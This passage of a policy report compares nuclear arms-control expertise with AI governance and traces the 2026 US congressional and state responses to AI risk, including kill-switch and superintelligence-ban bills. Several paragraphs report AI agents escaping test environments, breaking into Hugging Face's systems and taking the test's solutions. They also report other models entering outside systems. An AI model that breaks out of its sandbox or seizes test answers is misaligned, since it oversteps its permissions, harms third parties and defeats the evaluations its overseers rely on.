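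Companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero, so an agreement among a few governments would not cover most developers directly. But private ownership makes AI easier to control in one way, because a government can license, inspect or fine a company on its own territory, which it cannot do to a rival country's weapons laboratory.

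Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one changes how others treat that country, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. They accept that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Much of the disagreement depends on this judgement, because many advocates of nuclear-style controls are thinking mainly of superintelligence, while Horowitz and Kahn are thinking of AI as a general technology.

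The alternatives that critics propose would still need specialists to run them. Horowitz and Kahn suggest imitating bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules about behaviour, such as the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required each navy to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggest that countries could give similar notice of AI incidents or large training runs. Someone would have to define an incident and decide whether a notice was complete. If the technical comparison between nuclear technology and AI fails, a fellowship should probably teach less about uranium and more about aviation safety and drug approval, but it could still recruit and place people in the same way.

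### Finding employers for the graduates

Nuclear specialists could find work that did not depend on philanthropy, because governments needed people to design weapons, guard material, negotiate treaties and check compliance. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the IAEA added professional staff and exporting countries wrote lists of equipment that required safeguards. Each list created years of work for officials who could recognise the equipment.

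Unlike the nuclear field, AI has no treaty inspectorate that needs staff. Offices are keen to host Horizon fellows, but they do not pay them. The TechCongress fellows who became full-time congressional staffers are better evidence of demand for AI specialists, because Congress chose to pay them.

A defender of the nuclear model could reply that experts can help create the institutions that later need them. Scientists from Argentina and Brazil helped design the agency through which the two countries inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Similarly, a law requiring outside audits of AI models would create jobs for auditors, and people who understood audits would have to help write it. But if the law never passes, those jobs will not exist for this year's graduates.

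A cautious donor could therefore start with small classes that teach skills agencies already need, such as cybersecurity and buying AI systems. The donor could expand the programme when agencies start advertising jobs, and judge it by how many fellows the government employs at its own expense. AI companies will hire some of the rest, as they have hired some of RAND's fellows, but that does little to strengthen government.

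### Whether there is enough time

The Ford Foundation set aside money for its university centres in 1973, and Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar law 18 years later. If AI fellowships took as long, the first Horizon class, from 2022, would see a comparable result in 2040. The treaty system also developed slowly. Robichaud says it took three decades, and shocks such as India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, to make the system stronger and closer to universal.

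He finds this encouraging because weak early rules can grow stronger, provided there are enough warning signs. But many of the security practitioners Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed saw a serious chance of AI escaping human control within ten years, and anyone who agrees cannot count on having three decades.

Nuclear expertise also lasts longer than AI expertise. The physics of plutonium that a student learned in 1975 was still correct in 1995, but an AI specialist who spends two years in a Senate office may leave with an outdated idea of what the leading models can do. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on work by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that AI may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating about it.

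The early history of arms control is a better reply to this criticism than the university centres are. Several members of the Harvard–MIT seminar were working for President Kennedy within about a year of its start, because they already had reputations and knew people in government. A donor who expects rapid progress in AI should therefore favour senior engineers, former officials and people already working in Congress, and pay for short refresher courses once they are in post. Training graduates in their twenties makes more sense if the donor expects AI to advance slowly, or thinks governments will still be dealing with it in the 2040s. Few donors can be sure which will happen, so they have reason to fund both.

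The claim that Hiroshima shocked governments into acting on nuclear weapons is also too simple, according to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Countries did not sign the non-proliferation treaty until 1968, 23 years after the bombing. If an AI programme waits for a disaster before offering its experts, governments may still take decades to act.

### Careers that reward modest aims

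Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, then at Aberystwyth University, made the sharpest criticism of the profession itself. In *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), they argue that the profession's members gave up the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons because they would have lost money and influence by pursuing it.

Their argument starts with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in Article VI the countries that had them promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Neither superpower was going to disarm during the Cold War, so the experts turned to smaller goals. Some worked to keep the bomb from more countries and to limit the superpowers' arsenals. Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who had worked on non-proliferation policy under President Carter, argued that unequal possession of the bomb could be morally acceptable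 under certain conditions, including that countries kept it only for self-defence and tried to rely on it less.

Craig and Ruzicka accept that such compromises looked sensible at the time. They object to what happened in 1995, when the treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it. The Cold War was over, and countries without the bomb could have refused to renew the treaty, or renewed it only for a limited period, unless the nuclear powers began to disarm. Prominent experts instead supported a permanent extension, which the conference adopted without a vote. Craig and Ruzicka think the experts clearly did so because the profession would have lost its purpose, and probably its funding, without the treaty.

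Critics attribute three problems to the nuclear policy profession. Years of warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons gave the planners of the 2003 Iraq war a respectable justification, and few prominent experts openly opposed the war. The profession also tolerated hypocrisy. President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons, then committed $85 billion to modernising American ones, partly to get an arms treaty through the Senate. William Perry, who had helped develop the ideas behind Nunn–Lugar, applauded the deal. Lastly, radical ideas disappeared from serious discussion, including world government and Kenneth Waltz's argument that more nuclear-armed countries might make war rarer.

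The history is well documented, but the motive is inferred. Experts who believed that losing the treaty would lead more countries to build bombs would have given the same advice in 1995 even if nobody had paid them. In a shorter version of their argument, Craig and Ruzicka say they do not blame the Iraq war on the profession, and that the invasion might well have happened without it.

Craig and Ruzicka (2012) are less careful about money. In *Who's in, who's out?*, they call the field a "multibillion-pound industry", which is plausible only if the total includes government agencies. One of their spending examples is a $425,000 Carnegie grant that included a nuclear "boot camp" for students. The grant is smaller than the first-year cost of three ordinary Horizon fellows. In notes of a 2014 conversation with Robichaud, Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded that nuclear issues were underfunded compared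 with other issues of great concern. It also recorded that Carnegie funded no direct political advocacy, which fits Craig and Ruzicka's complaint that foundations avoided controversy.

The best defence of the profession is that modest aims can succeed where ambitious ones fail. If countries had called the nuclear powers' bluff in 1995, they might have got disarmament, but they might also have lost the treaty and got nothing. Craig and Ruzicka think only a world government could end the danger permanently, though they admit this might seem unrealistic. Ministries would have had little work for a profession that insisted on it.

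An AI field could face a situation like that of 1995. Suppose companies and governments agree to voluntary tests, hundreds of specialists get jobs running them, and the agreement comes up for renewal five years later. The specialists may know that the tests miss the most serious dangers, but opposing renewal would threaten their jobs. Before any negotiation, a programme could have its experts write down the weakest agreement they would support. It could also fund a few posts outside government for people who think the whole approach is mistaken, including those who want a ban on superintelligence and those who think the danger is exaggerated.

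The Iraq example implies a different precaution. An AI specialist who spends years warning about a rival country's data centres should say publicly what evidence would justify attacking one, before a government uses the warnings as a reason to attack.

### Donors and what they pay to hear

Craig and Ruzicka suggested that money kept nuclear experts within safe limits, but did not test the idea. Egeland and Pelopidas tried to test it in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They combined the top 40 foreign policy think tanks with the top 40 defence think tanks in a 2017 University of Pennsylvania index, which gave 53 because many appeared on both lists. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one that worked only on corruption and transparency, leaving 45.

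They then searched each think tank's website for donations from two kinds of "vested interest": companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons, and governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for donors.

Egeland and Pelopidas report that all 45 think tanks took money from at least one of the two kinds of donor. But their figures of 58 per cent for companies, 91 per cent for governments and 56 per cent for both add up to only 93 per cent (58 + 91 − 56), or 42 think tanks. The other three may be government institutes, which the sample includes. Either way, nearly all the think tanks took such money. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, the top-ranked defence think tank, received between about $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 such companies in its 2018 financial year.

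The interviews suggest three ways donors affect analysts' work. Direct censorship was rare, but one researcher said that a director had cancelled a project because its main funder objected. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to self-censorship. Egeland and Pelopidas think the third process, "perspective filtering", matters most. Donors rarely need to change an analyst's mind, because they can choose which analysts to support. An analyst may believe everything he writes and still have his job only because a donor likes his views.

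This is useful evidence that donors can influence research, but it does not measure how much they do. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and some of them suggested other interviewees. The definition of a vested interest is broad enough to include the governments of Norway and Canada, because both belong to NATO. A donation to a think tank may also have paid for work on trade or climate. Because nearly every think tank took the money, the researchers could not compare them with a group that had refused it. Egeland and Pelopidas say that they have shown the idea is plausible but have not proved it. Research on think tank funding published by Responsible Statecraft (2021) similarly acknowledges that it is not known how the millions influenced the work.

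The analysts disagreed about whether having several donors protects researchers. One said it increased intellectual freedom, while another said it obliged him to weaken his argument until nobody could object. An analyst whose main donor could not easily withdraw its money felt somewhat safer, which supports the case for endowments like the one Ford gave Harvard.

In AI safety, the largest foundation, Coefficient Giving, gives several times as much as the next, so funders could filter research more strongly than in the nuclear field. They would also tend to favour different views. Egeland and Pelopidas studied donors who benefit from existing weapons and may prefer reassuring research, whereas Coefficient Giving is worried about AI, so an analyst who thinks the danger is small may find it harder to get a grant. Politico's investigation raised a similar concern about how Horizon fellows were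 chosen.

Egeland and Pelopidas recommend that research institutions publish every donor and the size of each gift, and reject or limit money from anyone with a stake in the results. Pelopidas's own programme at Sciences Po in Paris refuses such money, according to their article for Inkstick. An AI programme could easily publish its donors. The rule on donors with a stake, applied strictly, would exclude both AI companies and foundations that want particular policies, leaving few large donors. It would be more practical for a donor to fund the programme for five or ten years at a time and let an independent panel choose the fellows. At least one panel member should disagree with the donor about the risk.

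### Why only nine countries have nuclear weapons

Supporters of the nuclear model can point out that fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than US officials feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight that might build them by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. Only four of the eight did, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons.

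The forecast may have been wrong, so the difference between it and the outcome doesn't measure anyone's success. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that every country able to build the bomb had done so, but there were only three examples. Forecasters generally assumed that technology was the main obstacle and underestimated how many governments would decide that the bomb was not worth having. Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that the word "proliferation", which came from biology, distorts the history by suggesting that weapons spread naturally unless somebody stops them.

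Robichaud gives four reasons why most countries chose not to build the bomb. The superpowers protected their allies and expected them to forgo nuclear weapons in return. Export controls and inspections made a weapons programme slower and more expensive. Countries that tried anyway faced the threat of sanctions and air strikes. Finally, most governments came to regard acquiring the bomb as unacceptable, and Robichaud thinks this may have mattered most.

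He spent more than a decade funding nuclear experts, yet he does not list their profession as a separate reason. Alliances depended mainly on American and Soviet power. Diplomats finished the non-proliferation treaty five years before Ford's board approved money for the university centres, so the centres' graduates cannot have helped to write it. Experts deserve more credit for the export controls, because somebody had to decide which pumps and metals exporters should report, but many of those experts worked for governments. Their contribution to changing attitudes is the hardest to judge, because photographs and survivors' accounts from Hiroshima had already shown people what the bomb did.

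The strongest case for crediting experts comes from Argentina and Brazil, rivals with advanced nuclear programmes, neither of which had joined the non-proliferation treaty. In 1985 they set up a joint working group of scientists and officials, which became a permanent committee by 1988. It met every 120 days, alternating between the two countries. Its members exchanged technical information, assured each other that their programmes were peaceful, and designed a system of mutual inspections. The two presidents adopted their proposals, and an agency to carry out the inspections began work in December 1991. Sara Kutchesfahani, who studied the committee for her doctorate, concludes in Nuclear Engineering International that the experts helped end the rivalry.

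Other scholars give more weight to the return of democracy in both countries, economic liberalisation or the leaders' personalities. These explanations are compatible with hers. A newly elected president may want to end a nuclear rivalry but not know how to check that the other side has ended it too, and the committee supplied a way to do that. But the case is weak evidence that American foundations built an effective profession. The committee's scientists included staff of the two national nuclear energy commissions, and the contacts between the countries had grown partly out of a shared dislike of the international non-proliferation system.

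The profession had less success with the countries that already had nuclear weapons. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 between them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

A donor who wanted to repeat what the Argentine and Brazilian experts did would fund meetings between engineers from American and Chinese AI laboratories rather than begin with a fellowship in Washington. The engineers would meet three times a year to work out how each side could check the other's data centres without learning its trade secrets. They would need their governments' permission, and might meet for years before any leader wanted their findings.

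## What legislatures did, and how far advocacy explains it

Interest in catastrophic AI risk grew in Congress within a few months of 2026, while training specialists takes years. In April some lawmakers voiced fears at a little-noticed roundtable, and by September dozens were calling for new laws. By early December Congress had passed none of the bills that would regulate the most advanced models. Several states had acted, and the White House was trying to stop others from doing the same.

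### From an April roundtable to a September rush

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and policy specialists to a discussion called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Congressman Dave Min's official website, describes worries ranging from fake pornography to the use of AI in the war with Iran. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, didn't think AI would kill people but wanted the government to fund safety research.

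Mark Beall, a co-author of the Gladstone report, spoke for the advocacy group AI Policy Network. He warned that the country might lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress did not act on national security concerns. Many members were also uneasy about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from most customers because of its hacking ability. So members of both parties were talking about disaster before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though one subcommittee is weak evidence about the rest of Congress.

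OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two models, one of them unreleased, had left an internal hacking test, broken into Hugging Face's systems and reached the solutions to the test, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). On 23 July House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the letter asking for a slowdown in automated AI development. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems after leaving test environments.

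On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current employees publicly agreed. Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

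The day after Coxon's announcement, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agency like those that regulate nuclear energy and aircraft. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Sam Altman that a subcommittee Hawley oversees was investigating the Hugging Face attack. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes these responses. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) adds that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, told Washington to "wake up".

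The House had only four meeting days left before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and showed no sign of wanting anything broader. The Associated Press asked people in both parties and found none who expected a law soon. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). An AI system had already hacked a company and an insider had predicted human extinction, but neither had been enough to make Congress act.

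On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Paul feared the bill's requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. He had already told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a wider AI bill was impossible before the election and probably just after it.

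### The main federal bills

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make companies able to shut down their most powerful systems, and let Homeland Security order them to do it | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency | In the House, with Trahan rewriting it |
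| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican) | Require a kill switch, controlled by the company, in advanced models sold in the United States | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Introduced in both chambers |
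| Senate bill on catastrophic risks | Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make developers test models with government experts, to prevent nuclear or biological threats | Announced in September as in preparation |

Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the basic duty in his bill as the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

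The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors cited as their reason for introducing it. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and OpenAI's agents began the attack during a test. One of the models had not been released, so the company was not offering it to anyone. Read literally, the revenue rule might also exempt a new model in its first year on sale, because the model would have earned nothing the year before.

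Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, raised a different objection in the libertarian magazine Reason. He said that OpenAI's system had been directed to find security weaknesses and had done so, and that this does not prove the government needs a switch. He also expects companies to stop improving once they meet the official standard (Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026)). His first point is fair about the hacking itself, but OpenAI had not directed its models to attack Hugging Face, and people were alarmed because the models left the test.

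The FRONTIER Act fits the attack better. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, says that the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development or internal use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The government could therefore act before a company released the model. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in ControlAI's licensing plan. Its duties increase with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

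The Sanders–Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence, introduced on 23 September, goes much further. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty" (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, but it was unlikely to pass Congress (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

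What the ban would cover depends largely on how the bill defines superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the sponsors as defining it as an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already entered secured systems, and AI companies use their models to speed up research. The ban would therefore cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough, but it might cover none until very late in AI development if a system had to meet them all.

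Congress moved faster on AI-related issues that had little to do with extinction. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data centre costs. Members of both parties also wanted to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence authorization act, and one proposed measure would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, trace the new momentum to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive had an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned, but the board reinstated him after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors. *Superintelligence Strategy* also favours tighter control of chips, but the spy scandal did more to advance it that month than any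 argument about superintelligence.

### Laws in the states

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed a weaker successor, SB 53, in September 2025. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn about such risks.

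Encode AI and two other groups sponsored SB 53. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it, so the advocates' role is on the public record. Congress has no equivalent label, which makes advocates' influence there harder to trace.

New York followed with Alex Bores's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She first had much of it rewritten to resemble California's law, though New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. AI safety groups had campaigned for the act and technology companies had fought it. Both sides can claim to have influenced the result, because the act became law but the companies got some of its stricter requirements removed.

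The federal bills resemble the state laws. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53, and the AI Kill Switch Act uses the same 15 days and a similar figure of $500 million. Congressional staff may have copied these numbers from a law that companies were already obeying. If so, the advocates who worked on SB 53 influenced the federal bills without having to persuade each sponsor. But President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the operations threshold, so those advocates did not invent it.

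The White House intervened in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who used to work at Google, proposed a bill with much the same thresholds, and it passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with almost 70 per cent of the vote. His opponent may have lost for other reasons, but the White House's opposition to the bill evidently did not prevent Fiefia from winning.

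Industry groups wanted Congress to override such laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Using its own assumptions, it claimed that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Its campaign had gone badly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the association had asked him to veto.

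Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws and to have the Justice Department challenge state AI laws in court. Companies still faced different rules in different states, and only Congress could replace all of those rules.

### Why Lieu and Obernolte changed

In 2024 Lieu wanted to know what harm a law on advanced AI was meant to stop, and Obernolte called licensing the wrong path. Two years later Lieu wanted to let the government switch off a company's AI system, and Obernolte wanted to let it suspend a model's development. Both had moved a long way, but neither was proposing licensing. Under their bills a company could train and release a model without asking permission, and the government would step in afterwards or in an emergency.

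Lieu's change is easier to explain. By then, an AI system had done the kind of thing he had asked about. In July he said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking action, and that powerful systems could "go rogue". He also mentioned Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so the Hugging Face attack was only part of his case. His bill may also be popular with Democrats, who elected him to their fourth-highest House post in November.

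The July attack cannot have been Obernolte's original reason, because the FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that he and Trahan had released on 4 June. The draft would have blocked state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, objected to the three-year block.

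Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas the act covers: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. A Republican who dislikes regulation could reasonably prefer one federal law to a growing number of state ones. Obernolte gave both motives in July, when he said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules.

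Trahan's rewrite may show which motive matters more to Obernolte. On 19 November she released an outline under which states could keep any law stricter than the federal one, so companies would still face different rules in different states. She also wants companies to disclose when AI systems help build their successors, and to have that work audited. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If he leaves over the state laws, a single rule was probably a condition of his support, but if he stays, concern about catastrophe must matter more to him.

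Lieu accepts that federal law may replace state law, but only if states can add to it. He told companies that they could be regulated by the federal government or by 50 states. That argument works because states had already passed laws. By helping to pass those laws, advocates gave federal lawmakers who had never met an advocate a practical reason to act.

### Field experiments on lobbying

Political scientists have measured the effect of lobbying by choosing at random which legislators to approach, the kind of comparison that ControlAI's campaign lacks.

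Adam Zelizer arranged for randomly chosen members of a state legislature to receive briefings on particular bills, and found that the briefings made them more likely to co-sponsor those bills (*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, 2018). *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) found that legislators also took cues from colleagues. That supports García Martínez's habit of asking each supporter to suggest another parliamentarian, and would help explain why ControlAI gained signatures from people it had not briefed.

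However, *The Limits of Lobbying*, a later paper by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments with interest groups in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' support for the groups' bills. The lobbyists wanted something for themselves or their members, which may be why legislators discounted what they said.

These experiments could easily miss a modest effect, because legislatures are small. Suppose lobbyists approach half of 150 legislators, and about half of each group supports the bill. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points. Even an experiment on all 535 voting members of Congress would have a margin of more than 8 points, so it could miss the effect of a very successful campaign that won over 5 per cent of members.

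Messages from voters have produced clearer results. Daniel Bergan (2009) found that emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill substantially affected votes in the New Hampshire legislature. Bergan and Cole (2015) had constituents telephone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and estimated that the calls raised support by about 12 percentage points. ControlAI's emails to British parliamentarians seem to have achieved much less, at least measured by signatures. State legislators receive fewer messages than national ones and may take each more seriously.

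Campaign donations affect who gets to meet senior officials. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members of the group, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a randomly chosen subset of the offices that these members were donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. A group whose members are campaign donors therefore has an advantage over one like the Center for AI Policy, whose staff mostly met aides.

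None of these experiments concerned AI. Legislators have usually heard both sides of a dispute about smoking, whereas many knew almost nothing about AI, so a briefing on AI could change their views more. But co-sponsoring a state bill carries little political risk for a legislator, while voting to shut down part of a rich industry could carry a great deal. The experiments suggest that briefings can win signatures and sponsors from people with no firm opinion, but they give little reason to expect the same briefings to win a contested vote.

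### What moved Congress

Politicians mostly gave recent incidents as their reason. Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face incident, and Sanders's office listed the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI bills because agents had escaped from controlled environments. But politicians who had wanted a law for years would also cite recent incidents, so we can't tell from their explanations when they made up their minds.

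The text of the AI Kill Switch Act suggests that the idea predates the Hugging Face incident. Two days is little time to write a bill with a cost threshold and a system of fines, and a bill written in response to the incident would probably have covered that kind of attack. Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation* reports that ControlAI, the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI all supported the bill. SB 1047, sponsored by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, would already have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the Center for AI Policy's bill had also included emergency powers.

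Green-Lowe had predicted this pattern when he argued for having a plan and friendly staff ready before a disaster. Advocates can fairly claim to have kept the idea of a shutdown power under discussion, but Lieu may not have needed them. He has a degree in computer science, had worried about AI since at least 2023 and could have thought of a kill switch himself.

Advocacy is a more plausible explanation for the superintelligence ban than for the kill switch. The ban is a much less obvious response to the hacking of a company, and ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, and Yudkowsky and Soares had all asked for one before the summer. Yudkowsky and Soares's book had also reportedly persuaded Casar, which is a more specific link than any between a briefing and a bill in Congress. But Sanders had long distrusted technology billionaires and might have proposed something similar without Casar.

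Coxon's warning had the quickest visible effect. By Segerie's count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026, after three years of advocacy. Dozens demanded action within three days of Coxon's post. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that it was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher".

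That can't be literally true of everyone who worked on AI in Congress, because the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Silverman may still be right about most members, since few sit on any one subcommittee and advocates in Washington mainly briefed aides. He was giving an impression, and nobody appears to have surveyed members about whom they had met.

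Coxon was saying what advocates had said for years, so the different response was probably due to who was speaking and when. He had just left one of the companies at his own expense, his former colleagues agreed with him, and voters could read the exchange. Members who had ignored private briefings now had to respond publicly. In 2023, Wasil had met aides who were worried but lacked a reason to act, and Coxon gave the members they worked for such a reason.

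He did not persuade everybody. The top Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, so that other staff would not have to study the subject. A lawmaker can therefore support a new institution without accepting the argument that led others to propose it.

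Some of the September proposals also predated the post. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had met the House Democratic leader the week before to discuss a special AI committee. Foster had visited the Center for AI Policy's exhibits in 2025, but his background as a physicist may have mattered more.

Public opinion helps explain why members thought it safe, or necessary, to speak. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC pollsters in September that AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier because of public interest and the new state laws. But these opinions, like the votes on data centres, may not reflect worry about loss of control.

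Incidents and Coxon's warning explain why so many members spoke up between July and September. Advocates' earlier work better explains why some of them had a kill switch or a ban ready to propose. State laws and public opinion made federal action attractive to people who were not especially afraid of extinction. These judgements are tentative, because they rest mostly on the order of events.

Better evidence could come from records that campaigners and congressional offices already have. ControlAI knows which offices it briefed before September. A researcher could compare how those members reacted in the week after Coxon's post with the reactions of similar members it had not briefed, matched by party, committee and past statements on AI. The comparison would still overstate advocates' influence, because they tend to meet offices that are already interested. Dated drafts of the July bills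 would also show which passages existed before the attack and who had suggested them.

### The backlash and the new Congress

Trump's allies David Sacks and Ted Cruz shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Proof that advocates had arranged his announcement would also show that advocacy explains more of what happened in September than it seems to.

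In the same week, Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also called the danger "scary stuff" on television and spoke hopefully of working with Klobuchar on her bill. He may have been suspicious of the people raising the alarm and still wanted credit for responding to it.

Trump rejected the argument outright, promising at the United Nations on 22 September to encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in. He also ordered American government documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence now have to explain to some listeners that they do not mean all AI.

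Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*), and they then lost both chambers. However, he had earlier said that he favoured kill switches, so he might still sign a kill-switch bill. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill in the weeks before the new members took their seats on 3 January 2027.

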